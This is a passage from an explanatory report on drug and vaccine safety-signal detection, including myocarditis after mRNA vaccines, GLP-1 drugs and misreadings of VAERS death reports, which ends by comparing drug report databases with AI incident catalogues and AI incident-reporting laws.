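| Confirmation | The PRAC member responsible for the drug, or a lead country | 30 days |
| Prioritisation | PRAC | Set by its meetings |
| Assessment | PRAC | 2 months for companies to send data, then 60 days |
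| Action | PRAC recommends, other EU bodies and national regulators follow up | Depends on the action |

At validation, reviewers check whether the reaction is already known, how strong the evidence is and how much the reaction matters to patients. At confirmation, the responsible member decides only whether PRAC should discuss the signal, and can decline if, for example, another product with the same active substance already lists the reaction.

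PRAC then decides how urgent the signal is and whether it needs more data, usually from the company that developed the drug. The time limits for confirmation and assessment add up to about five months, and some signals need several rounds. PRAC can recommend a label change, a letter to doctors, a new study or continued monitoring. In an emergency, a company must alert regulators within three working days, and regulators can act before the assessment is complete.

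Companies also search EudraVigilance, but since August 2025 they no longer have to send regulators separate notices of the signals they find there. A pilot that began in 2018 had produced 61 such notices, according to EMA. Regulators considered 13 valid and confirmed one. Companies could also report signals in their periodic safety reports or label applications, so the 61 notices don't include every signal they found.

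### Judging a single case

In the earlier invented case, the 71-year-old's face swelled a week after she started a new blood-pressure drug, which is plausible timing for a drug reaction. By contrast, a tumour found two days after a patient's first tablet was almost certainly there already.

Reviewers also check what happened after the patient stopped taking the drug, which is called dechallenge. She recovered, so the dechallenge was positive, but swelling often goes down by itself. A positive rechallenge, in which the event returns when the patient takes the drug again, is stronger evidence. Doctors seldom do this deliberately after a dangerous reaction, since a second swelling could block her airway. Many rechallenges happen because nobody suspected the drug the first time. Neither test helps much when the event is a death or a birth defect.

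Her aspirin is another possible cause, because aspirin can also make the face swell. If she kept taking it and still recovered, the new drug is the more likely cause. If she stopped both on the same day, reviewers can't tell from her recovery which one was responsible.

WHO and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) have a standard scale for such judgements, known as the WHO-UMC categories:

| Category | Typical case |
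|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing, no other explanation, improvement after stopping, a recognisable drug reaction, and a positive rechallenge if needed |
| Probable | Reasonable timing, other causes unlikely, improvement after stopping |
| Possible | Reasonable timing, but an illness or another drug could also explain the event |
| Unlikely | Improbable timing, and another plausible explanation |
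| Conditional | More information needed for a proper judgement |
| Unassessable | Missing or contradictory information that nobody can supply |

The woman's case is probable if she stopped only the new drug, and possible if she stopped the aspirin as well. "Possible" is a weak verdict, since a heart attack in an elderly man would be rated possible for almost any drug he had recently started. Even fifty possible cases don't amount to a certain one, because the same illness might explain them all. But a group of cases can show a pattern, such as the same delay in every patient or worse reactions at higher doses.

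### How many signals survive

EMA staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in 2025, of which 68% came from screening EudraVigilance and 27% from the scientific literature. By the end of the year:

- they had closed 894 (74%)
- they were monitoring 99 (8%)
- they were still working on 175 (15%)
- 33 (3%) had reached PRAC

PRAC assessed 60 signals that year, 33 from EMA and 27 from national regulators. Of the signals it had finished assessing by December, two-thirds led to a label change. If EMA's 33 lead to label changes at the same rate, about 22 of the original 1,201, or roughly 2%, will result in one.

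*Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update* (Insani, Pacurariu and colleagues, 2018) compared 101 signals that led to a label change with 71 that PRAC closed without action. Of the 20 signals with at least three kinds of evidence, such as case reports, clinical studies and animal studies, 18 led to a change. Signals with a plausible biological mechanism were also more likely to lead to one. PRAC rejected a suspected link between two arthritis drugs and brain tumours partly because the drugs' molecules are probably too large to enter the brain.

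Disproportionality didn't predict label changes: labels changed for 56% of the signals with a raised ratio and 60% of those without. The ratio may still be useful for screening, because reviewers had already filtered out most of the weak signals before PRAC saw them. A positive rechallenge didn't clearly predict a label change either, but the study counted a signal as having one even if only a single report described it.

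A label change is also limited proof that a drug poses a risk. Insani and colleagues found that case reports were the only evidence for 43% of the signals behind these changes.

### The FDA's procedure and its public list

The FDA gives the final decision to one official instead of a committee. FDA's *Collaborative Identification, Evaluation, and Resolution of a Newly Identified Safety Signal (NISS)* (2020) covers drugs, and works as follows:

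1. A staff member who notices a signal decides, generally within 45 days, whether it deserves a full evaluation.
2. If it does, a team investigates. It has 6 months if the risk could affect public health or the balance between the drug's benefits and harms, and 12 months otherwise. Some evaluations get up to 6 months more.
3. A senior official, often a director in the office that reviews new drugs, classifies the risk as identified, refuted or indeterminate and decides what to do.

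When the FDA tells a company to change a label, the company has 30 days to submit the change or a rebuttal.

The FDA and the EMA define "refuted" differently. The FDA calls a signal refuted only when there is adequate evidence that a link is unlikely, and it calls inconclusive cases indeterminate. The EMA calls a signal refuted when nobody can establish a causal link at that point, which could include cases with too little data.

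Under a 2007 law, the FDA publishes a quarterly list of potential signals from its drug reports. According to the FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, a listing means only that the agency is evaluating a potential signal. It doesn't mean the FDA has concluded that the drug has the risk, and it isn't advice to stop prescribing or taking the drug.

Many of these listings lead to action. In *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals*, Dhodapkar and colleagues (2022) followed the 603 signals the FDA listed from 2008 to 2019. Physician's Weekly (2022) reports that the FDA had resolved 68.5% of them by December 2021. Of the resolved signals, 78% led to regulatory action, nearly always a label change. That share is far above EMA's 2% because the FDA lists a signal only after its staff have judged it worth evaluating.

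The same researchers looked for other evidence to support the FDA's actions. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, published studies supported only about a third of the actions, and public assessments from Sentinel, the FDA's network of health data, supported none. Either the FDA had evidence it didn't publish, or it often acted on little more than the reports.

### Testing a signal in data with denominators

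Reports alone are sometimes enough to confirm a drug risk. For example, severe allergic reactions minutes after an injection need little further proof. Heart attacks and depression are harder to attribute to a drug because many people would have had them without it. To tell whether the drug adds cases, researchers need to know how many people took it and how many of them fell ill.

Trials provide both numbers but are usually too small for rare events, so researchers use existing health records. The Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD), which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs with several large health-care organisations, covers millions of patients. Sentinel relies mainly on insurance claims. Its partners keep their own data, run the FDA's analysis and send back the results.

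A typical study first defines the event and the period of risk, such as the week after a vaccination, then counts the events in that period and in a comparison group. Suppose 20 of a million people fall ill in the week after a vaccination, against 5 of a million similar people in an ordinary week. The risk is four times as high and the vaccine adds 15 cases per million, but a reporting odds ratio can't provide either figure.

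These studies can still give misleading results because diagnosis codes contain mistakes and people who take a drug may differ from those who don't. Clinicians often check the medical records behind the codes. For vaccines, researchers can reduce the differences between groups by comparing recently vaccinated people with people who had the same vaccine a few weeks earlier.

### Myocarditis after mRNA vaccines

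The FDA authorised Pfizer-BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine on 11 December 2020 and Moderna's a week later. By late April 2021, Israel's health ministry was examining about 60 cases of myocarditis in vaccinated people, mostly young men who had just received their second dose.

On 17 May a CDC working group described the same pattern in American reports. The cases occurred in adolescents and young adults, more often males, and usually within four days of vaccination. But the group noted that the rate of reports was no higher than the expected background rate. A week later it had figures by age, and VAERS held more cases than expected among people aged 16 to 24. Israel's ministry announced a probable link on 1 June. The CDC's outside advisers reviewed the evidence on 23 June and judged that the benefits still outweighed the risk. Two days later the FDA added a warning to both vaccines.

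An average can hide a risk that is concentrated in one group or period. *Surveillance for Adverse Events After COVID-19 mRNA Vaccination* (Klein et al., 2021), a Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD) study, used records on 6.2 million vaccinated people. Across all ages, the rate of myocarditis or pericarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle or the sac around it) in the three weeks after a dose was 1.18 times the comparison rate. The confidence interval was 0.79 to 1.79, which is consistent with no increase. Among people aged 12 to 39, the rate in the first week was about ten times the comparison rate, or 6.3 extra cases per million doses.

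Even that figure combines males with females and first doses with second ones. Oster and colleagues (2022), in *Myocarditis Cases Reported After mRNA-Based COVID-19 Vaccination in the US*, divided the VAERS cases up to August 2021 by the number of doses given. These are the cases per million within a week of a second Pfizer-BioNTech dose:

| Age | Males | Females |
|---|---|---|
| 12–15 | 71 | 6 |
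| 16–17 | 106 | 11 |
| 18–24 | 52 | 4 |
| 30–39 | 7 | 1 |

About one in a million boys aged 16 or 17 would normally develop myocarditis in a given week. After a first vaccine dose, the rate was 7 per million, so most of the risk came from the second dose.

Under-reporting could make these rates too low. In Israel, the health ministry asked hospitals to report all cases. *Myocarditis after BNT162b2 mRNA Vaccine against Covid-19 in Israel* (Mevorach et al., 2021) found 1 case per 6,637 males aged 16 to 19 after the second dose, or about 150 per million, compared with 10 per million for females of that age. The ages and follow-up periods differ from those in the American data, but in both countries young males were the group at risk, and the rates were roughly similar.

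The CDC later concluded that the vaccines cause myocarditis in adolescents and young adults, particularly males after the second dose. *The Complementary Components of the U.S. Vaccine Safety Monitoring System* (Morris, 2025) lists the evidence behind that conclusion, including VAERS, the VSD, an FDA system based on health records, and a network of clinicians who study individual cases. In June 2025 the FDA put a measured rate on the labels, about 27 cases per million doses among males aged 12 to 24 for the 2023–2024 versions of the vaccines.

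### Weight-loss drugs and suicidal thoughts

In July 2023 EMA announced that PRAC was reviewing reports of suicidal thoughts and self-harm in people taking semaglutide (sold as Ozempic and Wegovy) or liraglutide. Both drugs are GLP-1 receptor agonists, which treat diabetes and obesity. Iceland's regulator had raised the matter after receiving a few such reports.

*Disproportionality Analysis From World Health Organization Data on Semaglutide, Liraglutide, and Suicidality* (Schoretsanitis et al., 2024) found 107 reports of suicidal or self-injurious events with semaglutide in VigiBase up to August 2023. The reporting odds ratio (ROR) for suicidal thoughts was 1.45 (confidence interval 1.18 to 1.77), which gave some reason for concern. But a modest excess like that could come from the drug, publicity, or depression that patients already had.

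PRAC concluded in April 2024 that the evidence didn't support a causal link. The FDA had reached a similar preliminary view that January, but said it couldn't rule out a small risk. It then analysed 91 placebo-controlled trials. According to a Reuters story in the Deccan Herald (2026), 60,338 patients took a GLP-1 drug and 47,572 took a placebo. The drugs didn't increase suicidal thoughts or behaviour, or other psychiatric side effects such as depression.

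The evidence from ordinary use came from Sentinel. The Medical Letter describes a study of 2,243,138 people who had just started either a GLP-1 drug or an SGLT2 inhibitor, another type of diabetes medicine. Those on GLP-1 drugs had no higher risk of intentional self-harm than those on SGLT2 inhibitors. Health records and trials complement each other here, because records capture self-harm better than suicidal thoughts, which patients may never mention to a doctor, while researchers can ask every trial participant about them.

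On 13 January 2026, the FDA asked companies to remove the warning about suicidal thoughts from GLP-1 drugs that carried it (FDA, 2026). The warning predated the 2023 reports; the FDA had included it because of experience with earlier weight-loss drugs. Clearing the drugs took two and a half years from the start of PRAC's review, whereas the myocarditis warning came about two months after Israel's first public figures. Researchers can detect a tenfold increase in a rare disease quickly once they look at the right age group, but they need far more data to rule out a small increase in something as common as suicidal thoughts.

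## Why were vaccine reports to VAERS so widely misread?

VAERS holds reports of health problems that people had after vaccination. Politicians, social media users and a senior FDA official have presented these problems as caused by the vaccine. The mistake is easiest to make with deaths, because few people know how many deaths would follow vaccination even if the vaccine were harmless.

### Deaths that would have happened anyway

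Suppose a million people get a vaccine on the same day, and 1% of them would normally die within a year, which is close to the American average. That is 10,000 deaths a year, or about 190 a week. Even if the vaccine has no effect on anyone's health, about 190 of these people will die in the week after their injection. If doctors reported every such death, VAERS would list about 190 deaths that followed vaccination but were not caused by it.

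The number of deaths expected by coincidence soon after vaccination depends heavily on who gets vaccinated, and the first COVID-19 vaccines went largely to old people. Roughly 15% of Americans over 85 die each year, so about 2,900 out of a million would die in a typical week. The number would be somewhat lower among a million who had just been vaccinated, since people seldom get vaccinated when they are already dying.

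To find out whether a vaccine kills people, an analyst would compare the actual deaths with these expected numbers. VAERS can't supply the actual deaths, because nobody knows what share of them doctors report. Morris suggests calculating how low that share would have to be before the reports pointed to a risk. Suppose VAERS has 40 deaths from the first week for the million people above, where 190 would be normal. Those 40 reports could fit a harmless vaccine or a very dangerous one, depending on the share reported. There were fewer deaths than usual if doctors reported more than about 1 in 5, but 400, about twice as many as usual, if they reported 1 in 10.

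### How the database filled up

Reporting to VAERS is mostly voluntary, but the emergency authorisations for COVID-19 vaccines required vaccinators to report every death and serious health problem after vaccination, whatever they thought the cause was. An FDA staff review released by US senator Johnson (2026) describes this requirement and reports that about 1.4 billion Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna doses had been distributed in the United States by August 2025. With that many doses, the requirement would have produced thousands of death reports even if the vaccines had been harmless.

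Publicity also brought in more reports. Morris cites a study that found that nearly half of all VAERS reports since 1990 arrived in 2021, when Google searches for the database rose sharply. Reports of sunburn, toothache and abnormal dreams rose too, often tenfold or more. A steep rise in reports of an illness in 2021 is therefore weak evidence that the vaccines caused it.

The timing of the reports can mislead in a similar way. Johnson stresses in the letter that 9,329 of the 39,077 deaths reported after COVID-19 vaccination, or 24%, occurred within two days. Deaths unrelated to the vaccine would be spread fairly evenly over the following weeks, but reports of them would still cluster in the first few days, because a doctor or relative is much more likely to connect a death with an injection given the day before than with one given months earlier. Morris cites research from the 1990s in which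 45% of the events in VAERS happened on the day of vaccination and another 20% on the day after.

### From 3,000 deaths to 3.9 million

Senator Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican, has cited deaths reported to VAERS since 2021. That year CNN found that he had presented more than 3,000 death reports as deaths from the vaccines, according to IBTimes UK's *Did 3.9 Million Americans Really Die From Covid Vaccines* (2026). Johnson's adviser replied that the senator was not suggesting the vaccines had directly caused the deaths.

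The caveat had disappeared by April 2026, when Ron Johnson, chair of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, told a hearing that charts of VAERS reports alone should have set off the highest level of alarm (*Opening Statement of Chairman Ron Johnson*, 2026). The statement contrasts those reports with the 1976 swine flu vaccine, which the government withdrew after some 25 to 30 deaths and 500 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. The comparison leaves out how many people got each vaccine, and that investigators in 1976 had found the disorder more often in vaccinated people than in unvaccinated ones. A chart of VAERS reports can't show that kind of difference.

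The same statement cites V-safe, a system in which people used their phones to report their health after vaccination. Of 10 million participants, 7.7% sought medical care. Unlike VAERS, V-safe has a known number of participants, but it has no unvaccinated group, and many people see a doctor in an ordinary year.

On 9 May 2026 Johnson told a television network that the vaccines might have killed 3.9 million people. Johnson got this figure by multiplying the 39,000 deaths reported to VAERS by 100, arguing that a Harvard study had found that fewer than 1% of vaccine side effects reach the database.

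The claim that only 1% of vaccine adverse events are reported comes from a 2010 report on a project to automate reporting. Morris explains that the figure was a general remark in favour of automation, not a measurement, and that it covered complaints as mild as a sore arm. Studies that measured reporting of serious events found much higher shares. VAERS captured 13% to 76% of Guillain-Barré cases and 13% to 27% of severe allergic reactions, depending on the vaccine, and 47% of cases of a bowel blockage after a rotavirus vaccine.

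Even a correct multiplier would only give the number of people who died *after* vaccination. The 39,000 is a worldwide figure, and the FDA review puts worldwide distribution of the two main mRNA vaccines at 6.9 billion doses. If everyone who received one had a yearly mortality of 1%, about 1.3 million would die by chance within a week of a dose and about 4 million within three weeks. So 3.9 million deaths, if they had happened, would have been roughly what a harmless vaccine would leave behind. (IBTimes UK also faults Johnson for passing off worldwide reports as American deaths, but the words it quotes don't mention Americans.)

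### The FDA's review of child deaths

Vaccines may well have caused some of the deaths reported to VAERS, and finding those deaths means reading the reports. In 2025, FDA staff reviewed the reports of deaths in children, and people on both sides of the vaccine debate misread the result.

Vinay Prasad, who then ran the FDA's vaccine centre, wrote in a memo of 28 November 2025 that career staff had found at least 10 children who died "after and because of" COVID-19 vaccination, and that the real number was higher (*Deaths in children due to COVID-19 vaccines and CBER's path forward*, Prasad, 2025). The public first heard of this finding when the memo leaked. Prasad gave no details of individual cases. He said the staff had rated the deaths as likely, probable or possible, and he counted all of these as related to the vaccine. On the WHO-UMC scale, though, a "possible" case may just as well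 have another cause.

House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats (2025) objected within days that the memo went from "because of" in one sentence to "possible" in the next. Twelve former FDA commissioners also criticised the memo, according to KFF's *FDA Memo Linking COVID Vaccines to Child Deaths May Boost Uncertainty* (2025).

The staff review is dated 5 December 2025, but it became public only when Johnson released it on 11 May 2026, as Office of Sen. Ron Johnson's *PSI Chairman Johnson to Secretary Kennedy* (2026) records. It covers 96 deaths of Americans under 18 that VAERS had received by mid-August 2025:

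| Link to the vaccine | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Certain | 0 |
| Probable | 2 |
| Possible | 5 |
| Unlikely | 62 |
| Unassessable | 27 |

Most of the 96 deaths are of a kind that gets reported when everything must be reported. Suicide was one of the more common causes, and several very young children died suddenly for no known reason. The total is also not large. If 20 million children had a first dose, and 20 in every 100,000 children normally die in a year, about 77 of those vaccinated would die by chance in the week after that dose alone.

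The seven probable and possible cases are harder to dismiss. All seven children had received the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine and died of heart problems, and all had an autopsy. Five had myocarditis, which the vaccine is known to cause. One of the two probable cases was a 13-year-old boy whose symptoms began three days after his second dose.

The death of a 16-year-old boy four days after his second dose shows why staff often settled for "possible". His heart was inflamed, but CDC pathologists also found parvovirus B19 in it, a common virus that can cause myocarditis but can linger in a healthy heart too. He also had an unusual coronary artery of a type that doctors have linked to sudden death.

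Staff concluded that the five myocarditis deaths were new safety information and recommended that the labels of all mRNA COVID-19 vaccines mention fatal outcomes. So the review supports Prasad's view that the vaccine may have killed children, but not the claim that it definitely killed ten.

Some press coverage erred in the other direction. BioSpace's *FDA's own report shows no child deaths definitively caused by COVID vaccination* (2026) has an accurate headline, but a death can almost never be rated "certain", because dechallenge and rechallenge are impossible. FDA staff note in their review that such assessments rarely end in "certain" for any event. BioSpace also reported seven possible cases and two probable ones, when there were seven in total, counting both.

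Emails and drafts that emerged in June explain where the number ten came from. A letter of 16 June (Johnson, 2026) shows that staff first rated ten deaths as probable or possible, but by 5 December had moved three of them to "unlikely" or "unassessable". Prasad had therefore used the staff's own count, and the error was in the words "because of". The heading of the review's appendix still gives the earlier count, listing two probable and eight possible cases.

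Hoeg (2026), in *New Information Disclosed*, asks whether the staff changed their minds because they came under pressure after the memo leaked, and points out that the November email did not call the count preliminary. Prasad's memo, however, called it an "initial analysis". Hoeg began the investigation of these deaths as an FDA adviser and so is not a neutral observer, but some of Hoeg's questions about individual cases are good. One of the three deaths that staff removed was of a 15-year-old boy with myocarditis who drowned six days after vaccination. Hoeg also quotes James Gill, a pathologist whose team described the deaths of two teenage boys after vaccination. Gill considers parvovirus a "red herring" because the heart damage it causes looks different under the microscope.

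Staff warn in the review that experts can categorize the same case differently. Another group of doctors might have counted five deaths, or twelve. The counts of seven and ten are not measurements and can't be used to calculate a rate. The only dose figures for children cover those under 12, and six of the seven were older.

Other evidence suggests that such deaths are very rare. The physician Jake Scott lists some of it in CIDRAP's *Manufacturing a scandal*. At 38 American hospitals, none of 333 young patients with myocarditis after vaccination died of it. A Korean study found 184 cases and no deaths after 8.1 million doses in adolescents. But a study of hospital patients would miss a child who never reached a hospital, and at least two of the seven were found dead or unresponsive in bed.

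In a June 2026 letter, Johnson was still asking whether the FDA had acted on the advice about labels. The letter also mentions a February 2026 memo on people aged 18 to 24, in which staff rated three deaths as possibly due to a vaccine. On 20 November Johnson released an internal FDA memo on vaccine deaths and asked for more records, according to KFIZ's *Chairman Johnson Releases Internal FDA Memo on COVID-19 Vaccine Deaths* (2026).

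### Did the FDA's software hide signals?

Johnson's subcommittee has also accused the FDA of ignoring signals that its software hid. In March 2021 Ana Szarfman, a medical officer who had helped develop the agency's data-mining system, warned senior officials that masking would affect the results for COVID-19 vaccines. Szarfman then sent them an analysis using RGPS, William DuMouchel's newer method, which corrects for masking. It found 49 cases of extreme masking and about 25 signals that the older method had missed, including sudden cardiac death and Bell's palsy, a paralysis of the face. The subcommittee's Republican majority published a report for its hearing on 29 April 2026, and Office of Sen. Ron Johnson's *PSI Chairman Johnson Releases Report* (2026) summarises it.

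Szarfman and DuMouchel were right about the statistics. DuMouchel explains the problem in a set of FDA emails that the subcommittee released, *a more efficient way to find events of interest* (Niu, Menschik and Szarfman, 2021). In April 2021, DuMouchel had 34,256 reports from that year, of which 33,929, or 99%, named a COVID-19 vaccine. An analyst who adjusts for calendar year, as is usual, would therefore expect 99% of the 2021 reports of any event to name a COVID-19 vaccine. Even if all of them did, the ratio of observed to expected reports would be only 34,256 / 33,929, or 1.01.

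That year's reports could not have produced a safety signal for COVID-19 vaccines as a group, however dangerous a reaction to them had been. DuMouchel got larger ratios only by dropping the adjustment for year, which allowed comparison with reports from earlier years. A backlog probably made the imbalance worse, because the contractor that handled VAERS reports prioritized those on COVID-19 vaccines.

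The officials gave their reasons for not taking up the new method in emails. Manette Niu, who worked on vaccine reports, told Szarfman that other work had priority and that developing statistical methods was outside Niu's expertise. Niu still passed the results on to colleagues. One of them, Craig Zinderman, thought that asking Szarfman to stop sending them "would present a bigger problem".

In September 2021 Peter Marks, who then ran the vaccine centre, wrote to the head of the drug centre, where Szarfman worked, saying that Szarfman had instructions to "cease and desist". Marks called the analyses a "major distraction" that could "create erroneous conflicts that feed in to anti-vaccination rhetoric".

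That is a poor reason not to run a second screen. Medical staff could have checked 25 extra flags without publishing any of them, and the FDA knew its usual screen was close to useless for the vaccines that mattered most that year. The majority has a good case on this point. Speaking for the Democrats, Blumenthal (2026) reminded the hearing of the fear and death of the pandemic and the relief the vaccines brought (*Ranking Member Richard Blumenthal Opening Statement*).

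### Were the hidden signals harms?

Unmasking a signal does not confirm it, and there were good reasons to doubt many of these signals. In April 2021 DuMouchel reran the analysis on broader groups of events and was surprised at how many flags came up. DuMouchel had tried to exclude the symptoms of COVID-19 itself but thought some probably remained. Szarfman agreed that the flags for loss of smell came from the disease.

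Better data became available within months. The Vaccine Safety Datalink study by Klein and colleagues found no significant increase in Bell's palsy or heart attacks in the three weeks after an mRNA vaccine.

Szarfman's later analyses also produced signals for death and sudden death after both mRNA vaccines. The duty to report every death after COVID-19 vaccination could have caused these signals even if the vaccines did no harm. Other vaccines had no such general rule, so deaths would make up a larger share of reports for COVID-19 vaccines than for others. RGPS can't adjust for a reporting rule that applies to only one group of vaccines.

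Heart inflammation was a real side effect of the mRNA vaccines. On 25 April 2021, Szarfman pointed out to colleagues that RGPS detected heart problems after both vaccines better than the older method did. Those problems were already in the news, and the FDA added its myocarditis warning two months later based on other evidence. RGPS might have strengthened the case for that warning, but the emails don't show that the FDA would have added it much sooner.

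Morris had noted before the Senate report that the PRR can miss real risks and flag false ones in a campaign like this. In his opening statement, Johnson considers only the missed risks. He treats the raw VAERS counts as "overwhelming evidence of harm" and masking as the reason officials overlooked it. Marks was right to worry about how people would use the results, but stopping the analyses was the wrong response.

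### Publishing counts

The VAERS website warns that the system "is not designed to determine if a vaccine caused a health problem", but people who quote the numbers leave the warning out. Printing the expected count next to the reported one would probably help more. For example, "40 deaths reported, about 190 expected by chance" is harder to misuse than "40 deaths", although someone would have to estimate the 190 and explain that doctors don't report every death.

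Withholding the data doesn't prevent misreading either. According to BioSpace, the FDA promised to publish its analysis of the child deaths by the end of 2025. It didn't, so for five months the public had Prasad's number without the cases behind it. The Senate majority also quotes a CDC official who thought the CDC might have asked the FDA to stop sending weekly data-mining results because of freedom-of-information requests. Emails like that make it easy to believe the results were damning.

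Anyone who publishes counts over time should also mark the dates when reporting rules changed. In October 2026 the US health department announced a plan to pay doctors who report suspected vaccine side effects (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). If the payments work as intended, reports will rise even if the vaccines are as safe as before. On a chart without a note about the payments, that rise would look like a new danger.

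Counts of AI incidents have already caused a similar misunderstanding. In 2026 the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, published a blog post saying that fraud using deepfakes (faked video, images or voices) was "now a default business model". Four days later *The Guardian* ran a headline about deepfake fraud "on an industrial scale" and attributed the finding to a study. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), one of whom works for the organisation that runs the database, describe the episode in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* as a warning to people who run such databases.

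The headline may well be true, but a growing number of entries can't show that, because wider use of the tools or more press attention would also increase the count. A headline like *The Guardian*'s can add to the count by prompting more stories about deepfake fraud, which then become new entries.

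## What reports of AI failures exist, and how do they differ from drug reports?

Public records of AI failures include incident catalogues, which volunteers or software compile mostly from the news. A few new laws require AI companies to report serious incidents, but the authorities that receive these reports don't have to publish them. The closest thing to a drug-report database covers only AI medical devices, whose makers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions.

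### The incident catalogues

The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, had numbered its entries up to 1,828 by mid-November 2026. The actual total is slightly lower because editors retire a number when they merge duplicate entries. By comparison, the FDA received about 6,600 drug reports on an average day in 2022.

Most entries begin when someone reads an article and submits it. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), the database had received 5,866 submissions by about May 2026, 84% of them from 123 named people. The database's contents therefore depend a good deal on what those people read.

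An editor then decides whether the article describes an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires a specific event and a harm or near harm that goes beyond routine inconvenience. It also requires that the harm probably wouldn't have happened in the same way without the AI system. A voice-cloning scam counts as a near harm if a bank employee stops the transfer at the last moment. A chatbot's wrong answer that nobody acted on usually doesn't count. Editors record allegations without ruling on whether they are true, which is one thing the catalogue has in common with drug reports.

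In the database, an "incident report" is an article or other document about an incident. Ten newspaper stories about one crash would be ten reports attached to a single incident, whereas a drug regulator would treat ten reports of one patient's reaction as duplicates.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a much larger catalogue, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which relies on software instead of contributors. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, its source is Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the events into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and irrelevant news. In early December 2026, the monitor listed about 19,565 incidents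 and hazards, up from 14,530 in the spring.

Many of these entries aren't product failures. Of nine entries dated 2 December 2026, six were hazards, including a warning from Elon Musk that AI could wipe out humanity. Two of the three incidents were disputes over the data companies had used to train their models. One event can also have several entries, because the software may treat related articles published more than four days apart as separate events.

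The AIAAIC Repository (AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies) began in June 2019 as a private project on risks to companies' reputations, according to OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*. It has more than 1,000 entries, according to an undated beSpacific notice, *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*. The public can submit cases through a form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, on which AIAAIC asks particularly for demonstrable harms and for controversies involving secrecy about a system.

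| Catalogue | Size | Who adds entries | What one entry covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | About 1,800 (November 2026) | Editors, from documents that contributors submit | An event in which AI did harm or nearly did |
| OECD monitor | About 19,565 (December 2026) | Software that sorts news articles | A cluster of articles about an incident or hazard |
| AIAAIC Repository | More than 1,000 (undated) | Editors, partly from public submissions | An incident or controversy |

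### Why a catalogue is not a report database

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu et al., 2025) distinguishes "accident catalogs" of unusual, large-scale events from databases in which individuals report what a particular system did to them. Drug regulators have the second kind. An accident catalog covering thalidomide might have had one entry on birth defects, with McBride's letter and hundreds of newspaper articles attached, while a report database would have had a separate report for each child whose doctor wrote in.

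Two events of different scale each count as one incident in the AI Incident Database. Incident 1824 is a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. Incident 1825 is a self-driving bus that hit a stone wall in Japan without injuring anyone.

The number of cases found in these catalogues varies widely with the catalogue and the counting rule. Mengesha and colleagues searched them for cases from 2025 in which chatbots encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm among Americans. The OECD monitor had 77 matching entries, but removing duplicates and general stories about the problem left only three individual cases. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries, which a language model estimated to cover between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Nearly all of those instances came from two entries on wider patterns, one of them based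 on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking.

The catalogues also lack the ordinary complaints that make a drug's ratio possible. Of the 542 Dutch reports on diclofenac, 512 had nothing to do with anaphylaxis, and the calculation needs those reports as much as the other 30. Suppose 1% of the problems that people have with one chatbot involve self-harm, compared with 0.1% for its rivals, and the rest are mostly wrong answers and billing errors. If users reported a tenth of all problems, the table might look like this:

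| | Self-harm | Other problems |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 10 | 990 |
| Rivals | 10 | 9,990 |

The ROR is about 10. Now suppose the only record is a catalogue, and journalists have covered five self-harm cases for the chatbot and five for its rivals. Newspapers don't report billing errors, so the right-hand column contains only other newsworthy events, such as lawsuits over training data. With 2 of these for the chatbot and 20 for its rivals, the ROR is again 10. If eight more authors sue the chatbot's developer, the ROR drops to 2, although the chatbot is as dangerous as before.

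A drug report needs only one person who suspects a problem and fills in a form. An AI failure must pass more stages to reach a catalogue. Mengesha and colleagues list six: someone must notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and disclose it, and then the story must be picked up for the catalogue and judged to be in scope. If half of the cases reaching each stage passed it, 1 in 64 would reach the catalogue.

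The share of failures that reach an incident catalogue varies greatly by type. A chatbot's shocking reply to an American user has a good chance of being included. A credit-scoring model that gives lower scores to applicants from certain postcodes, in a country where few people speak English, may never be included, because no single applicant can see the pattern. Publicity therefore affects nearly every entry in a catalogue, while in a drug database it affects some drug-event pairs much more than others.

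Editors' interests also affect the numbers. The AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July 2026, but Atherton (2026) warns that some reflect older events that editors had gone back to research, including a concentrated set from Kosovo. An algorithm like EMA's, which detects sudden increases, might have raised an alert about AI in Kosovo even though only the editors' research had increased.

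Incidents can also enter the database years after they happen. The Taiwanese scam began in 2022, prosecutors indicted 57 people in September 2026, and the database had an entry for it by November.

Looking at shares instead of totals can correct for overall growth in coverage. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts its entries into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage, but that share still depends on what interests journalists. Catalogues are more useful for finding a single striking case, like the one readers of *The Lancet* found in McBride's letter, because their entries often contain much more detail than a drug report.

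### What the law makes companies report

The EU's AI Act has separate reporting duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and for the most powerful general-purpose models, which it classes as posing "systemic risk". California and New York have laws for companies that develop the most advanced models. The duties, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, and Mengesha and colleagues describe them, are in outline:

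| Law | Who reports | What | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | EU AI Office |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services |
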